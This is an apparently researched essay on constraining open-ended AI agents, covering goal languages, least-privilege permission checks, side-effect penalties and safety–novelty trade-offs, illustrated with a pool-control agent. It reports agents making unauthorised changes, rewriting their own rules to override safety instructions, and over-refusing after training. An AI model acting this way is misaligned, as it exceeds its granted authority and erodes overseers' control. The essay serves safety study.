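An overseer could set limits in advance instead of judging each goal as it appears. Some limits restrict which goals the agent may adopt, and others restrict what it may do or change, regardless of its goal.

Suppose an agent that controls the lights, music and timetable at a public swimming pool decides that swimmers should feel as if they were floating in space. It could not have adopted this goal if its designers had allowed only goals about saving heat. If they had instead only blocked its access to the chlorine supply, it could keep the goal but could not poison anyone in pursuing it.

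### A language for goals

Designers can limit an agent's goals by giving it a small language to write them in. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, built such a language from games that people made up. They asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game, then translated 98 of the games into short programs. The language has words for objects, for relations such as "in" and "on", and for order in time, such as "then" and "until". Each program defines both the goal and how to measure success, so a computer can run it on a record of someone's play and return a score.

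The researchers then used a computer system to generate new games. It learned to tell the human games from scrambled versions, repeatedly altered game programs, and kept the best of each kind it found. Some of the new games were of kinds that people had also invented, and others were not. A hundred people rated a mixture of human and machine-made games without knowing which were which.

The raters saw no significant difference between the human games and machine-made games of the same kinds. On five-point scales, they rated machine-made games of new kinds about one point lower than human games for how easy they were to understand and how fun they would be, and 1.4 points lower for how human they seemed. One of these games combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, which made sense separately but not together. Even within a fixed vocabulary, the goals least like human ones were the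 hardest for people to understand, and the study did not ask raters whether the games were safe.

A closed vocabulary produces unforeseen goals because its words combine. A language with 5 actions, 20 objects and 10 places allows 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 one-step goals, which designers could check in a week or two. If a goal can be a sequence of three steps, there are 1,000³, or a billion, possible goals. The language that Davidson and colleagues built allows infinitely many programs.

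A harmless vocabulary can also express a harmful goal. One person's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without breaking anything on it. If an agent wrote the same game without the last condition, it would score points for a throw that smashed everything there. Designers could remove throwing from the language, but they would lose many of the games. Some worthwhile goals don't fit such a language at all. Davidson and colleagues give the example of "I want to do well in school", which has no obvious translation into a program.

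### Small steps and written rules

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping an agent's exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. This is easiest when designers can measure how far a new behaviour is from the safe ones and danger grows gradually with that distance. If the pool has always been safe with its lights at 80%, they might let the agent try anything from 75% to 85%. But when goals are written as sentences, a small change in wording can make a goal much more dangerous, as when "with" becomes "without" in "Let children use the deep end with a lifeguard". Sheth and colleagues propose that a language model could estimate how risky such a goal is, but the model would then be judging the goal, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

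Designers also have to decide whether the limit can move. If the agent must stay within five percentage points of the original 80%, the lights will never dim below 75%, but the agent will soon run out of new things to try. If every setting that causes no trouble becomes a new starting point, sixteen steps of five points will take the pool from 80% to complete darkness.

A limit on how novel or complex each step may be has a similar purpose. It gives overseers time to understand one change before the next, and would work well with approvals that expire. But it doesn't limit how dangerous a change is, since a very simple goal like "turn off the lights" could cause harm and an elaborate one like staging a water ballet might not.

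Written principles can apply to any goal, even one nobody foresaw. Sheth and colleagues accept that principles can't cover every unsafe behaviour, but expect them to prevent some kinds. But agents don't reliably follow even clear instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks and told them to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of their runs on ambiguous tasks, they made a change without asking, for example by forwarding one of two emails that both matched the description.

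An agent that can edit its own instructions may also weaken the principles it started with. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants with this ability. Some assistants wrote themselves a rule for all future tasks after finding it useful once, and later followed it instead of their original safety instructions.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Least privilege is a long-standing principle in computer security that each program should get only the access it needs. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that this principle suits agents better than training them to refuse dangerous requests. A model can learn to recognise an insult from its words, but a command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user has authorised it, so the model can't learn from the command alone when to refuse.

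Li and Zhao write A for the authority that the user has granted and auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses. The action stays within its limits if

auth(a) ⊆ A

which means that everything the action uses is included in the grant. A separate program can check this before each action and then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. At the pool, A might include the music, the timetable and any light setting above 50%. The program would stop the agent from changing the chlorine level whether the agent wanted to save money, create a feeling of floating or achieve something that nobody could understand. The overseer would not have to judge the goal or predict where it would lead.

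Such checks can block attacks with little loss of performance. In *ToolFence* (2026), Li, Cao and Xiao tested a system of this kind on agents that attackers tried to trick. With one model, the attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without the system and never with it, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by two percentage points. But the system works out the permissions from the user's request, and an invented goal doesn't come from a request. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an open problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise describes writing access rules as an unsolved problem, even for agents with assigned tasks.

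Designers could give the agent the same permissions for every goal. This avoids judging goals, but the permissions have to be broad enough for the most demanding goal they want to allow. They could instead restrict the agent more tightly by fitting the permissions to each goal, but someone must then judge whether the goal justifies the access it needs. Otherwise an agent could gain access to medical records by inventing a goal that requires them.

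Permitted actions can also do harm. The pool agent might dim the lights to 51% to make the water feel like space, and a lifeguard might then fail to see a child at the bottom. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when an agent completes a harmless task but causes harm along the way, and warns that the success may reassure people. If swimmers praise the new lighting, the manager has less reason to ask the lifeguards about it.

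The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs in the office experiment. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal support ticket. Changes counted as unauthorised if they went beyond the request, and many would have done little damage. The researchers had specified which changes each task allowed, so a sufficiently detailed list of permissions could have blocked the unauthorised ones, but nobody can write such a list for a goal that the agent hasn't invented yet.

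Permissions can also become dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem in organisations with several agents. Suppose one agent at a swimming pool can read swimmers' medical forms and another can post text on the lobby screen. Neither could publish the forms alone, but they could do it together if they can send each other messages.

### Penalties for side effects

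Designers can also limit the effects of an agent's actions, without listing every action it may take. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets how much the difference counts. Suppose a robot can reach its destination slightly faster by breaking a vase in its path. The penalty for breaking the vase should outweigh the time saved. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette should outweigh that penalty.

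A badly chosen baseline can cause problems. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, so it may take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

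Their measure of difference, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states. While all three are whole, the agent can reach all eight states. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so d = 7/8 = 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. An agent that had to break one vase would then have no reason to spare the others.

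The method avoided these problems in small simulated worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues do not call it a complete solution. It relies on the reward r to determine how much damage a goal can justify, and an agent that invents its own goals may also set their rewards. With β = 10, breaking one vase subtracts 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. That penalty would deter an agent that gained 3 points by breaking the vase, but not one that had set its goal's reward at 100. Designers could cap r at 4, but then no goal, however good, could justify breaking even one vase.

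The penalty also misses anything that the description of the world leaves out. If the pool's computer tracks only light, temperature and chlorine, dimming the lights incurs no penalty, even if a swimmer drowns as a result, because the agent can turn them up again. Adding swimmers to the description would help, but the basic formula could still give a drowning the same penalty as a broken vase, since each makes half the states unreachable. Designers would have to give lives more weight, and they can do that only for things they have thought of.

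### Finding good results without trying catastrophic ones

A simulated pool would let the agent try its ideas without endangering anyone. If an experiment went badly, the designers could restore an earlier copy. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) describes the drawback as a "sandbox paradox" in which agents need real, complex surroundings to develop fully but are confined to controlled ones for safety. Some results are also dangerous as soon as people learn about them. If an agent discovers a simple recipe for a poison, people who have read it will still know it after the designers restore the computer.

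A safe search would have to avoid catastrophic products altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem "selective discovery" and proposed two tests of it in 2020. In the simpler test, a program searches for as many new ways for a robot to move as it can, without ever trying one that hits a wall. In the other, the program receives a list of things to produce and a list of things to avoid. It must find excellent examples of things on the first list without finding a single good example of anything on the second.

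Wanted things can be closely related to forbidden ones. For instance, a search for drugs that slow the heart may lead towards poisons that stop it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a program could use such relationships to steer away from danger. But their test supplies the list of forbidden things, whereas an overseer of invented goals also has to worry about things that should be on the list but aren't.

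In a long search, each candidate must carry a very low risk of catastrophe. Suppose a program tries a million candidates, and an overseer wants at least a 99% chance that none is catastrophic. If every candidate carries the same independent risk p, then (1 − p)^1,000,000 must be at least 0.99, so p can't be more than about one in 100 million. Researchers would need about 300 million trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the risk is this low. Such a search could be practical only if its setting made failures harmless or there were some other reason to trust it.

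### Should anyone build open-ended agents?

If limits can't make these agents safe enough, people could decide not to build them. Hughes and colleagues give the strongest reason for building them. They argue that a superhuman AI would, by definition, do a wide range of things better than any person, so it would have to discover things that people don't know. They doubt that anyone could collect all the necessary knowledge in advance, so the system would have to propose ideas, test them and build on the results, much as scientists do. They add that people will need such discoveries to manage the risks of powerful AI.

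This is a good argument that superhuman AI needs open-endedness, but it doesn't show that the AI must choose its own final goals. One example Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies that surprised expert players of the board game Go. Its designers had fixed its goal, winning, and it could only place stones. Hughes and colleagues would point out that AlphaGo's narrowness also limited its usefulness, since new science may require ideas and actions from many fields. They also say that nobody should build a powerful open-ended system until the safety problems they describe have been solved.

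*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building fully autonomous agents, which it defines as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set beforehand. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which functions exist, so they can block a dangerous one, but an agent that writes its own functions may find a way around the block. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

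Their case is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible. But they base it on a review of possible benefits and harms, and don't measure how much risk each step in autonomy adds. The ban also wouldn't settle what to do about invented goals. Szeider's agents invented goals with little more than a notebook, while an agent that writes unrestricted code may be working on a goal that a person assigned. And an agent that runs its own code inside firm limits on file and internet access would not count as fully autonomous, so the ban would still allow much of what Hughes and colleagues want.

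### Does safety have to cost speed or novelty?

Sheth and colleagues take a position between these two. They want open-ended AI to continue, but argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. The best argument for this is that overseers have limited time. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week and needs one hour to check a familiar goal and four to check a strange one. The reviewer can check 40 familiar goals or 10 strange ones, so an agent that invents 40 strange goals a week must either wait or pursue 30 of them unchecked.

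This shows a trade-off for one reviewer with one set of tools. If an AI critic cut the time needed to check a strange goal to two hours, the reviewer could check 20 with the same care. Some safety measures may also involve no trade-off. If no worthwhile goal at the pool requires the agent to control the chlorine, blocking its access makes the pool safer without making the agent slower or less inventive. Sheth and colleagues could reply that designers will eventually run out of such easy improvements, which is plausible, but nobody has measured when that happens. Their evidence is the rapid growth of OpenClaw, whose registry of add-ons reached more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Without a comparison to a slower or less inventive system, this evidence doesn't show what caused the vulnerabilities.

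Das and colleagues come closer to a measurement. Their assistants could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools during early tasks. They completed 47.2% of later tasks, while assistants that could not change themselves completed 35.7%. They also behaved unsafely on 43.9% of later tasks, while the unchanging assistants never did. But the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the self-changing assistants would fail, so that gap is much larger than it would be on ordinary tasks. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the rates of unsafe behavior were about 32% for the self-changing assistants and 24% for the others. Every final test had a safe solution, and Das and colleagues conclude that agents can become more capable without giving up safety.

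*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline when agents learned from harmless experience. Letting them learn from refusals as well made them safer, but they then refused too often. This is evidence of a trade-off in one training method, and another might do better.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and present a proof that a group of agents can't keep evolving in complete isolation and stay equally safe. They write π* for the human standard of safety and Θ_t for the state of the agents at round t. Isolated agents receive no new information about the standard, so the information they hold about it, I, can't increase:

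I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

The ≤ allows the information to stay the same, so this step alone doesn't prove a decline. The paper adds that agents that retrain only on samples of their own output may lose whatever the samples leave out, which is a good reason to expect a decline. But the result applies only to isolated agents, and agents aren't isolated if an overseer keeps correcting them.

The trade-off is therefore common in current systems, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. Sheth and colleagues recommend setting the balance for each use, with more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. At the pool, the manager could let the agent choose any music but require the lights to stay at full brightness whenever someone is in the water.
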